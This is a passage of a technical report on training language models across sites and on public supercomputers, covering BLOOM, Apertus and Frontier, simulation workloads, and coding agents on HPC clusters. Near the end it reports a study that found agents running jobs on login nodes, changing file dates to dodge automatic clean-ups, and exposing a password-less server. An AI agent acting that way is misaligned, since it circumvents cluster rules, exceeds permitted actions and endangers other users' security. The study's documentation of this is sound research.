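The closest match to the 98% is a test on a different network. In Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, state-owned China Telecom says it trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over a 500 km fibre loop between Beijing and Tianjin. The test reached 97–99% of the speed of a single data centre. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* describes an apparently similar test that used a 175-billion-parameter model and 120 km of fibre, and reached over 95%.

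These results are plausible because the fibre was fast. The 500 km link carried 3.2 terabits per second, so a full gradient of the model would cross it in about 0.9 seconds, compared with 28 seconds on a single 100-gigabit-per-second line. China Telecom also split the model partly by layers, so much of the data could be sent while computation continued.

But the result covers only speed. China Telecom doesn't say whether it finished training the model or how good the model was, and 1,024 GPUs would fit easily in one building. A run with 50 times as many GPUs would finish each step sooner or process more data per step, so it could need a much faster link to stay at 98%. The test shows that a rich operator can run a medium-sized job across two nearby sites as if they were one, but not that SCNet's users can do the same.

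### How companies train across sites

Companies that train one large model at several sites usually avoid the difficulties of public pools, where the machines are of different makes and each has its own operator and users. According to 周 and colleagues, these companies choose two or three centres with the same chips, in the same city if possible, connect them with their own fibre, and manage all the servers with one system. Google said in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest model across several data centres, over a network fast enough to synchronise at every step.

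Google is also developing DiLoCo for sites with slower connections. In April 2026 it announced a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Sending a full 16-bit gradient over such links would take 38 to 96 seconds. Google says its method was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

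In the new version, sites don't have to wait for each other. Each site keeps training and sends one fragment of its model to a central program at every step. The program can update the shared model after receiving a fragment from only one site, though it usually waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to sites that processed more text. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site copies a recent version of the model when it returns.

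Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the models on standard questions. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens in eight separate groups, scored 69.8 on text, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. This result is much better than the one from Snellius, LUMI and Frontier. Google's sites exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps instead of every 100, and its researchers had tuned the method for years, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

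In a simulation of hardware failures in a system with 1.2 million chips, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method. This improvement might be the main attraction for companies, which already have good networks but lose a lot of time to broken chips. It matters less to a university with a few hundred accelerators.

The table compares the main experiments. It leaves out the weapons laboratories, whose published results say little about the runs between sites.

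| Experiment | Largest model | Type of training | Connection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | 0.6 billion | From scratch | Ordinary research networks | Slower and worse than one site |
| Four Energy Department machines | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | Research networks | Better than any site's own model |
| Google, four American regions | 12 billion | From scratch | 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than synchronising at every step |
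| China Telecom, Beijing and Tianjin | 177 billion | Speed test | 3.2 terabits per second | 97–99% of single-site speed |

All the low-communication runs used far less computing than frontier training runs. Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/30,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, that run would have needed less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's computing. Other groups may have trained bigger models this way. The leading companies have strong reasons to make the method work, and if it fails at large sizes, they will probably find out before any public pool does.

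### What a public pool could gain

Even perfect cross-site training would help some pools much more than others. A joint run on Europe's four largest public machines could be at most about 1.6 times as large as a run on JUPITER alone, and a loss of quality like the one in the three-site experiment could easily cancel that gain. The H100-class machines on NAIRR's list are closer in size, and together they have 2.2 times as many accelerators as the largest, Vista, but the total is still small.

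Mixed hardware would be another problem in Europe. Google combined two types of its own chips whose speeds differed by 18%, then added another 10% of random variation. Its method kept every chip busy and produced a model as good as one trained by waiting for all of them. But when the central program updated the model without allowing extra time for slower sites, scores fell, from 37.6 to 25.7 on questions about images. The chips in Italy's Leonardo run at about a third of the speed of JUPITER's, a far bigger difference than Google tested.

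Pooling looks more useful for a project that has won small grants at several centres but can't get a large one anywhere. A team with 200 accelerators at each of three sites could train one model on all 600 and continue with 400 when one site closes for maintenance. The team would need about the same software as SURF and Oak Ridge used, and their code has been released. But it would need three successful applications, and three operators willing to let its jobs run at roughly the same time.

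## Project reports: language models trained on public supercomputers

Researchers have trained complete language models on several public supercomputers. The largest with a detailed public account is Apertus, which Swiss researchers trained on Alps in 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and 0.7% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. On basic language tests it roughly matched company models of the same size, but it scored far below them on knowledge, coding and mathematics.

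### BLOOM on Jean Zay

The first big attempt to train a language model on a public supercomputer produced BLOOM in 2022. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project, called BigScience, and the French government subsidised time on Jean Zay, a national machine near Paris. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, count over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries.

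BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The run used 384 A100s for nearly four months, or about 1.08 million GPU-hours. Six times parameters times tokens gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so utilisation was

*3.9 × 10²³ ÷ (1.08 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32%.*

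That was a good result for a public machine, but BigScience had made the model too large for the computing available. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter. Weeks after the run began, DeepMind published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter makes better use of a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, BigScience should have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. A project with one large allocation can't easily correct such a mistake, because it has no computing time left for a second run.

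BLOOM used about 15% as much training compute as GPT-3.5, a model from the same year. Apertus, trained three years later, used 17 times as much as BLOOM but only 1.3% as much as Grok 4.

### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

In late 2023 many news sites wrongly reported that researchers had trained a trillion-parameter model on a small part of Frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model with only 3,000 of its GPUs* is typical, and incorrectly puts the share at 8%.

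The headlines about training a trillion-parameter model on Frontier referred to an engineering study by Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*. The team tested how fast Frontier could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters, and ran the largest for only ten steps to measure its speed. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, the training lasted a few hours and used about 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what a finished model would need. Dash and colleagues give a larger figure for a full run, 20 trillion tokens, which is 200,000 times what the test used. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, complained that people who wrote such headlines either didn't understand AI or hadn't read the study.

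The study used about 4% of Frontier. It counts each accelerator as two GPUs, so its 3,072 "GPUs" are 1,536 accelerators. The 8% figure comes from confusing these GPUs with whole accelerators.

The study is still useful, because it shows what a full run would take. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each half-accelerator has 64 gigabytes. The team spread each copy of the model over 512 halves. They split individual layers only among the eight halves inside one node, where links are fastest, and placed different groups of layers on different nodes. The largest test ran six copies side by side and reached 32% of peak speed, or 61.2 teraflop/s per half. At that speed, training on 20 trillion tokens would take

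*1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3,072 × 6.12 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or 20 years.*

All of Frontier would need about ten months at the same efficiency, which it probably wouldn't maintain. The whole machine could hold 148 copies of the model, and each copy processed 1,600 passages of text per step to keep its chips busy. With passages of 2,048 tokens, a step would cover about 485 million tokens. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with more than 16 million tokens per step, and they warn that very large batches can make training fail. A team would have to use smaller batches and leave many chips idle, or find a training method that works with larger ones.

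The other obstacle was that nearly all the standard training software assumed Nvidia chips, so the team had to convert code and get AMD's help with missing parts. That work seems to have been useful for AMD machines in general. Researchers in Finland later completed Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model, on LUMI, which has the same chips as Frontier.

### Apertus on Alps

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), names about 100 contributors. They trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each.

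*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign from the engineers' side. Preparation began in 2024, and the main training lasted from March to early August 2025. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model first, which took about three months on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. They released both models in early September.

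At its largest, the run occupied 38% of the 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps. Few public projects get this much computing. The run used about 6 million GPU-hours, roughly six times as many as the average American INCITE project and 120 times the maximum EuroHPC Fast Lane grant.

#### Turning a shared machine into a training cluster

Alps also serves weather forecasters, climate scientists and people running ordinary simulations. CSCS had already built software that divides the machine into separate virtual clusters, each with its own settings. An engineer can move nodes between clusters by relabeling and reconfiguring them. During the campaign, the machine-learning cluster had about 1,500 nodes with four GPUs each, which was over half of Alps.

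This arrangement let CSCS add nodes as the release deadline approached, and keep training on fewer nodes when other urgent projects needed most of the machine. It also let engineers postpone an update that other users wanted, or change drivers and system settings for Apertus without affecting the weather forecasts.

The batch queue needed changes too. CSCS raised the time limit to 48 hours, reserved a set of nodes for large jobs, and included spare nodes in case some failed. A three-month run still had to consist of at least 45 jobs, which the team chained together:

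1. A job starts from the last saved state and checks that training is working.
2. It puts the next job in the queue, with an instruction not to start until the current one ends.
3. It saves the model every 250 steps, which at full speed is about every 24 minutes.
4. A few minutes before the time limit, the scheduler sends a warning. The job saves once more and stops.
5. The next job starts on the reserved nodes.

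The same procedure limited the work lost to hardware failures. The engineers expected a failure every few hours and planned for several hundred over the campaign. With this schedule, each crash set the work back by at most 24 minutes, plus the time to restart.

#### What broke

The early runs were slow and erratic. Most of the causes had nothing to do with the model:

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
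| Many projects used the same disks | Training speed rose and fell with other people's work | Moved the training data to solid-state storage |
| Urgent network messages waited behind ordinary traffic | Exchanges between GPUs slowed down on large runs | Corrected the network software to give them the right priority |
| Two network programs had mismatched versions | Unstable exchanges and slow restarts | Settled on one tested combination |
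| A bug in the Linux operating system | Nodes crashed during long jobs | Changed Nvidia's driver to avoid the bug |
| Linux kept copies of files in GPU memory | Training ran out of memory | Cleared the copies and rejected nodes with under 90% of GPU memory free |
| A driver feature moved data into GPU memory automatically | Constant interruptions on some processors | Switched the feature off |
| A bug in Nvidia's compiler | Large jobs almost always crashed at the start | Installed a newer version |

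Some of these faults were old. Linux developers had published a fix for the operating system bug in 2022, but the newest version of the operating system that CSCS had approved for Alps didn't include it. Short jobs on a few nodes would rarely have triggered the bug, but a two-day job on a thousand nodes was much more likely to.

A later fault shows the arithmetic. While the team was preparing to refine the model with reinforcement learning, two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port and crashed. Coles and colleagues put the chance at about 0.6% on a small scale and 78% on 256 nodes. If each node has an independent 0.6% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of 256 fails is

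*1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%,*

which is almost exactly what they found. A fault that a small research group would hardly notice can therefore make a large run impossible.

Storage problems returned after the engineers thought they had solved them. The smaller model processes text faster, so it read the 63 terabytes of training data at a higher rate than the larger one, even on fewer nodes. Loading the program files also overloaded the disks, because each node had to read a 20-gigabyte package at the start of a job and a thousand nodes did so at once. CSCS fixed this by spreading the package across more disks.

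The project sometimes disrupted other users' work. Preparing the text took only about 60 node-hours, but it loaded the shared disks so heavily that other projects had trouble using them. The team also checked which websites had opted out of AI training, which sent so many requests from CSCS that internet providers suspected a cyberattack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every project on Alps could have lost access to outside services. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling.

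CSCS worked with engineers from Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer, to fix many of the faults. A smaller centre might not get as much help from its suppliers.

#### How fast the run went

The published totals of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 6 million GPU-hours imply 312 teraflop/s per GPU, or about 32% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This utilisation is the same as for BLOOM and Frontier, and a little below the 35% used above for JUPITER.

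But the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and the slow early period. At the best speed, 723 tokens per second per GPU, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days on 4,096 GPUs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic, even with everything already set up. Average utilisation over those 90 days would be about 21%. If JUPITER's users lost as much time, a 90-day run on the whole machine would supply about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6.5 × 10²⁵. The lower figure is probably the better estimate for a public centre's first large run, though the second should go faster.

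The team also tried 8-bit training, but it raised throughput by 26% instead of doubling it. After about 300 billion tokens, the model's error suddenly jumped, so the team went back to 16 bits. Companies do train at 8 bits, but a public team can't assume that 8-bit training will help without a lot of preparation.

#### How good the model was

The table compares the finished 70-billion-parameter model with three others, using scores from the technical report. Meta released Llama 3.3 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so both were already old when Apertus came out. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that, like the Swiss team, publishes its data and code.

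| Test | Apertus-70B | OLMo 2-32B | Llama 3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Knowledge, in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Choosing how a passage continues, in many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Coding and mathematics, average | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions, average | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |

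A lack of computing power doesn't explain the gap with Llama. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about the same number of tokens, so the two models took nearly the same number of FLOP to train. OLMo 2-32B took about a sixth as many and still did better in English.

Several other things probably contributed. Most of the competing models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which especially helps with mathematics and code, and Apertus had not. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, which helps less on English tests. The team also suspects it set the learning rate, the size of each update, too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, but it had no time to test other values at full scale. That model was only modestly better than the 8-billion-parameter one, which fits this explanation.

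The team released 16 small models in June 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Apertus 1.5 followed in July and handles images and audio, as Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* also lists reasoning and longer inputs among the additions. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, counts over four million downloads and some real uses, but finds that weak results on key tasks still make it hard for Apertus to compete.

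### Other models from public machines

The next table lists some of the main language models trained on public supercomputers. "Computed" means the figure comes from the formula, not the developers.

| Model | Machine | Starting point | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | From scratch | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ (computed) | Open, with limits on use |
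| Poro-34B (2024) | LUMI, Finland | From scratch | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Fugaku, Japan | From scratch | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²² (computed) | Its own terms |
| Bielik-11B v2 (2024) | Helios and Athena, Poland | Mistral 7B | 11 billion | 400 billion | 2.6 × 10²² (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
| Minerva-7B (2024) | Leonardo, Italy | From scratch | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
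| Teuken-7B (2024) | JUWELS, Germany | From scratch | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ (computed) | Apache 2.0 for the commercial version |
| ALIA-40B (2025) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | From scratch | 40 billion | Over 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B (2025) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | From scratch | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
| Poro 2-70B (2025) | LUMI, Finland | Llama 3.1-70B | 70 billion | 165 billion | 6.9 × 10²² (computed) | Meta's Llama licence |
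| Apertus-8B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | From scratch | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ (computed) | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | From scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use and change a model, including for profit. For Bielik and Poro 2, the token and FLOP figures cover only the additional training, not the earlier training by Mistral and Meta.

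Apertus-70B took more computing to train than the other ten models combined. Spain's ALIA-40B is the only other model that took at least a quarter as much. Most of the rest took about as much as a normal research grant allows, or a little more.

OpenEuroLLM, an EU project with 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, began in February 2025 and aims to cover all the EU's official languages. Its first releases were small reference models for comparing training data. Each had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP (computed), which is too small for the table.

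### What the models are for

None of these projects could expect to beat the leading companies. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects and found other motives, such as wider access to AI, open science, stronger regional industries and support for more languages.

Language coverage is the most common public argument for these projects. Apertus's training data include 1,811 languages, but some have very little text, and including a language doesn't guarantee that the model is good at it. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, is a fair test because companies have little reason to work on it. In October 2026 *Lia Rumantscha*, an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reported that Apertus had become clearly better at Romansh. The Romansh language organisation said its translation system had contributed to the improvement, so the gain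 came partly from people who knew the language, not just from a large training run.

The results on local knowledge were weaker. The Swiss team wrote its own test of facts about Switzerland. Before the final tuning, Apertus-70B scored 60.2 on it, compared with 68.6 for Llama 3.1-70B, trained by an American company, and 72.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, trained by a Chinese one.

Legal compliance is a stronger reason. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the files in January 2025 and applied the restrictions they found to everything collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. This method is limited because the team treated a missing file as permission and checked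 only the websites that supplied the most text. They also deleted email addresses and bank account numbers.

The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its sources. During training, they left about 2% of tokens out of the error calculation so that the model wouldn't learn to complete passages word for word. To test this, they planted passages from old books in the data, repeating some up to 128 times, and the model rarely reproduced them. Outsiders can check this because the team published its data pipeline, code and intermediate versions of the model. They couldn't run the same experiment on Llama because Meta doesn't publish its training data.

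The last motive is to train staff. CSCS engineers now know how to keep thousands of GPUs working on one job for months, and are turning their temporary fixes into permanent services. One service tests every node just before a job starts, so that a faulty node doesn't waste an expensive run. These improvements will also help researchers who never train a language model.

### Training anew or adapting an existing model

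Instead of training a model from scratch, a public team could continue training a company's open-weight model on local text, which is far cheaper. Poro 2-70B took about 1% as much computing as Apertus-70B. At 35% utilisation, that is 55,000 H100-hours, slightly more than one Fast Lane grant. At €2 an hour, it would cost about €110,000, compared with €12 million for Apertus's 6 million hours. The adapted model also starts with the knowledge in the company's model, which in Llama's case was much greater than in Apertus.

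Some public teams have adapted existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Bielik's developers started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model, enlarged it by repeating some of its layers, and trained it on mostly Polish text. In Finland, Poro's developers trained Poro-34B from scratch but adapted Llama for Poro 2, which used only a third as much computing for a model twice as large.

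The Swiss team's main answer is that adaptation can't fix the original data. If a company trained its model on pirated books or on pages whose owners had objected, further training on clean text doesn't remove them. An adapted model also inherits the company's licence, and nobody outside the company can study how the first training run shaped it. These problems matter to a court, a ministry or a researcher who studies training, but much less to a hospital that only wants a competent model in Finnish.

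Independence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because Apertus ran on American chips and its developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to sort some of the data for the final tuning. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, argues that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. Switzerland can decide what goes into its model and keep using it whatever Meta does, but it can't produce the whole system alone.

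The staff argument is better, although it doesn't mean every country must train its own large model. Most of the faults on Alps appeared only at the scale of thousands of GPUs, so a team that adapts small models wouldn't learn to deal with them. But a few centres could build that experience and share it, as CSCS has done by publishing what went wrong.

The two approaches can be combined. The canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus adapted for in-house translation, so it benefits from the documented data without paying for a new model. Europe probably needs only a few fully open base models, trained on its largest machines, which everyone else can adapt. But unless their developers first close much of the gap with Llama and Qwen, most users with a small grant will sensibly start from the company models.

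## Workload records: simulation and scientific AI on the same machines

Training Apertus took about 6% of the GPU time Alps can supply in a year. Much of the other work on public supercomputers is physical simulation, and scientists now often combine simulation with AI in one project. AI agents now also use a lot of computing time. On Harvard's cluster, the fifth of users who run coding agents account for 43% of the GPU time. Chipmakers are cutting back the 64-bit arithmetic that simulation relies on, and emulating it on AI hardware has so far worked well only for some programs.

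### How a simulation uses a supercomputer

A simulation of the weather or of the air around a wing divides space into cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, pressure and velocity. Each processor gets a block of cells, and the program repeats a short cycle:

1. Each processor copies the cells along the edges of the neighbouring blocks. Programmers call this border the halo.
2. It calculates new values for each of its own cells from the old values of that cell and its neighbours.
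3. The simulated clock moves forward by one time step.

For heat spreading through a solid, the second step could be

*T′ = T + k × (sum of the six neighbours' temperatures − 6T),*

where T is the cell's temperature and k depends on the material, the cell size and the time step. If a cell and five of its neighbours are at 20 degrees, the sixth neighbour is at 26 and k is 0.1, the cell warms to 20.6 degrees. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many of them, and the time step usually has to shrink too. If it also halves, the run needs 16 times as much computing.

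The halo limits how many processors can share a problem. A block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells has a million cells and a halo of about 60,000, or 6%. If eight processors divide that block, each processor's halo is 12% of its cells. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), which covers a particle physics program that ran on LineShine, describes keeping the halo in the fastest memory, next to the cores that use it.

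Memory speed often limits simulations more than arithmetic speed does. A calculation like the one for heat does about half an operation for every byte it reads, while AI training multiplies large matrices and reuses each number many times. Memory can limit simulations without a regular grid even more. *CerebroSim* (2026), a simulation of a human-sized brain on LineShine, reached 24 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, which is about 1% of those nodes' 64-bit peak.

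| | Grid simulation | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Often 64 bits | Mostly 16 or 8 bits |
| Contents of memory | One copy of the cells, spread over all the processors | Many copies of the model, plus its gradients |
| Network traffic in each step | Mostly borders, sent to neighbours | Gradients, averaged across the whole machine |
| Usual limit on speed | Memory | Arithmetic and the network |
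| Job length | From minutes to months, often as many separate runs | Weeks or months for one model |

Some simulations need as much of a machine as a large training run does. According to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026), an American climate model with 3.3 km cells simulated 419.5 days of climate per day of computing on 8,192 of Frontier's nodes. At that speed, simulating a century would take 87 days on most of the machine. A more efficient model can need much less computing. French researchers simulated 124 years of the global atmosphere with 2.6 km cells. According to *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026), this took computing equal to about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the national weather service.

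### Combining simulation with AI

LineShine has produced some of the largest examples of simulation and scientific AI on the same machine. Dongarra counted 14 entries from the machine for this year's Gordon Bell prizes, which reward feats of scientific computing, and six of them became finalists. Most of the figures come from the teams themselves.

#### A trained model inside the simulation

Even with 1 km cells, a climate model can't calculate every swirl of air or droplet in a cloud. It uses approximate formulas for whatever is smaller than a cell, and these can take a lot of computing. LineShine's Earth simulation replaces some of them with trained models, for processes in the atmosphere and for one type of ocean wave. This cut the computation needed by 62%, so the same machine time covers about 2.6 times as much simulation. The full model, with atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, simulates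 about one year per day.

That is a big saving, and the rest of the model still follows physical equations. But Dongarra's report doesn't compare the accuracy of the two versions, which matters most for a climate unlike the one in the training data.

#### A model proposes and simulation checks

In LineShine's drug screen, an AI model searched 10 trillion possible compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. It could build compounds only through known chemical reactions, so that chemists should be able to make them. Detailed simulations checked some of the candidates, and the model learned from the results. The scheduler let the two kinds of work run separately so that the fast AI tasks didn't have to wait for the slow simulations.

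The headline number is easy to misread. The run used 12.45 million cores, so each compound got

*12.45 × 10⁶ × 22.6 × 3,600 ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 0.1 core-seconds,*

far too little for a detailed simulation of each one. The AI model must have rejected nearly all of them by itself, and the result is only as good as its judgement. Dongarra names no compound from the screen that anyone has made or tested.

The same method works on a much smaller scale. In *PerovAgent* (2026), an AI agent designed molecules to coat tiny crystals. Each search used one GPU on Perlmutter in Berkeley for an average of 4.4 hours, enough for about 200 molecules at 1.34 minutes each. Quantum simulations then checked selected candidates, typically on eight GPUs each. A project like this would fit into the smallest research grants.

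#### Simulation as training data

Scientists can also run a simulation many times and train a model to imitate it. *Machine learning emulators of dynamic global vegetation models* (2026) describes 19 such models, which predict how much carbon the world's plants and soils take up. Most took 100 to 240 GPU-hours to train, on chips two generations older than the H100, and the two largest took up to 680. A trained model predicts a year in half an hour on four GPUs. The researchers estimate that one of the original simulations would need about six hours on 44 CPU cores, based on scaling from a run on a finer grid.

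Training is therefore worthwhile only if people use the model a lot. The model learns the simulation's mistakes as well as its physics, and it may cover much less than the simulation does. *EC-EarthFlow* (Whan, Mücke and van der Wiel, 2026) describes a model trained on more than two centuries of simulated climate, but the model predicts only temperature.

Some scientific models are big enough to need a supercomputer for training. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes models that predict the forces between atoms. Researchers trained them on LineShine and on a second Chinese machine, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 accelerators in all. That total is almost exactly the size of the largest published job in Zhengzhou, so the second machine may be part of the same system. China Daily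 described the Zhengzhou cluster as dedicated to AI for science, and training these models would fit that description better than training a chatbot.

#### Other simulations on LineShine

| Subject | Scale | Use of AI or lower precision |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic material | 1.34 trillion atoms and their spins | Not stated |
| Turbulence near a wall | 1.5 million time steps | Stores numbers at 32 bits, with 64-bit arithmetic where it matters most |
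| Earthquake | A trillion grid points | Mixed precision |
| Air around a whole aircraft | 10 billion cells | AI helps the calculation settle faster |

The turbulence run is a useful exception to the rule about precision. Many programs could probably use 64-bit arithmetic for only part of their work, but someone has to find out which part.

### AI agents as users

In December 2025, SCNet launched an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, splits a research task into steps, finds computing time, runs the simulation software and writes a report. Xinhua's *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025) says it handles nearly 100 common tasks and cuts a day's work to about an hour. The announcement includes no test. Most of the time saved is probably in preparing jobs and reading results, because an agent doesn't make the simulation run faster.

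Many researchers installed commercial coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, without waiting for their computing centres to offer one. These agents use a supercomputer through the same commands as a person. In the cases *ASCEND* (2026) describes, an agent on a laptop read the cluster's rules, wrote the code, submitted the job, read the error logs, fixed the fault and tried again. The researcher set the goal and approved requests for machine time.

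The best evidence on how agents behave comes from *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), which recorded activity on Harvard's cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The cluster's 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs in that period. Agents work under their owners' accounts, so the team identified them by checking which program had started each command on the login nodes. People who ran agents were 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs, 29.1% of the CPU time and 42.7% of the GPU time.

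These shares don't show that agents caused all of that use. Heavy users may simply be keener to adopt agents, and they may still submit some jobs by hand. The differences in behaviour are harder to explain away:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Jobs that finish within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Questions to the scheduler per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
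| Time to revise and resubmit a job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Same memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

The last row favours the agents, since a job that has run out of memory will usually do so again. But the agents tend not to retain such lessons between sessions. Among agent users with failed jobs, 57% had the same failure on separate occasions.

Agents put the most strain on the shared disks. In *SC'26 recap*, his account of the year's main supercomputing conference, Lockwood (2026) cites the Harvard team's talk as saying that agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did. The paper gives a ratio of 28 for tools that read and edit files, counted per job submitted. Agents make so many calls partly because a language model can take in only so much text at once, so they read long files in many small slices. Lockwood adds that the models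 learned from developers on laptops and in private test environments, where nobody else needs the disk. On a supercomputer, each call also goes to the servers that keep track of files, and one agent searching a large directory can slow down every other user.

Zheng and colleagues also found agents running computations on login nodes and changing file dates so that automatic clean-ups would not delete old files. One agent opened a server to the public internet without a password. In about three weeks, 127 secret access keys were exposed on the cluster.

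*Diamond Agent* (2026) reports that some centres have limited agents on login nodes. Zheng and colleagues think a ban would be hard to enforce and would give up the agents' benefits, so they want schedulers to notify agents when a job's status changes instead of letting them check repeatedly. Diamond Agent works this way, and in two tests it slept through remote jobs of 37 and 84 minutes without making any status calls. It can also operate several supercomputers at once, checking a user's credits and choosing a machine for each job. A pool with only a shared portal could use such an agent to get some of the benefits of a shared scheduler without persuading its centres to change their software.

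At the conference, Lockwood found that some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared for agents. Mid-sized centres with less experienced users had dealt with agents more.

### How much time goes to each kind of work

Harvard's records divide machine time by who used it, not by what they computed. The cluster supplied 724,120 GPU-hours during the study, about 58% of what its 2,000 GPUs could have delivered, but the total does not show how much went to training, simulation or inference (running a trained model). A scheduler normally records how many chips a job held and for how long, so a centre has to ask the user or examine the program to find out what the job did.

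Training's share is clearer on Alps, at least for one project. While the Swiss team was training Apertus, CSCS had assigned over half of the machine's nodes to machine learning. But the final run's 6 million GPU-hours were about 6% of a year's capacity. Language-model training can therefore dominate a public machine for a few months while using a small share of its annual capacity. The 6% excludes failed runs, experiments and other teams' AI work, so the total for machine learning was certainly higher.

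Inference is the hardest workload to measure. In his overview, Lockwood reports that many centres have started running AI models for their users, faster than he expected, but he doesn't give the share of machine time this takes. The categories themselves are doubtful because some projects combine them. In one job, LineShine's drug screen trained a model, ran it on trillions of compounds and simulated some of them.

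Hours are also a poor measure of how hard the chips worked. On the Harvard cluster, 44% of the jobs in the team's GPU analysis made little use of either the processor or its memory, and only 21% used both heavily. A centre might gain some AI computing capacity by letting small jobs share a GPU.

### The dispute over 64-bit chips

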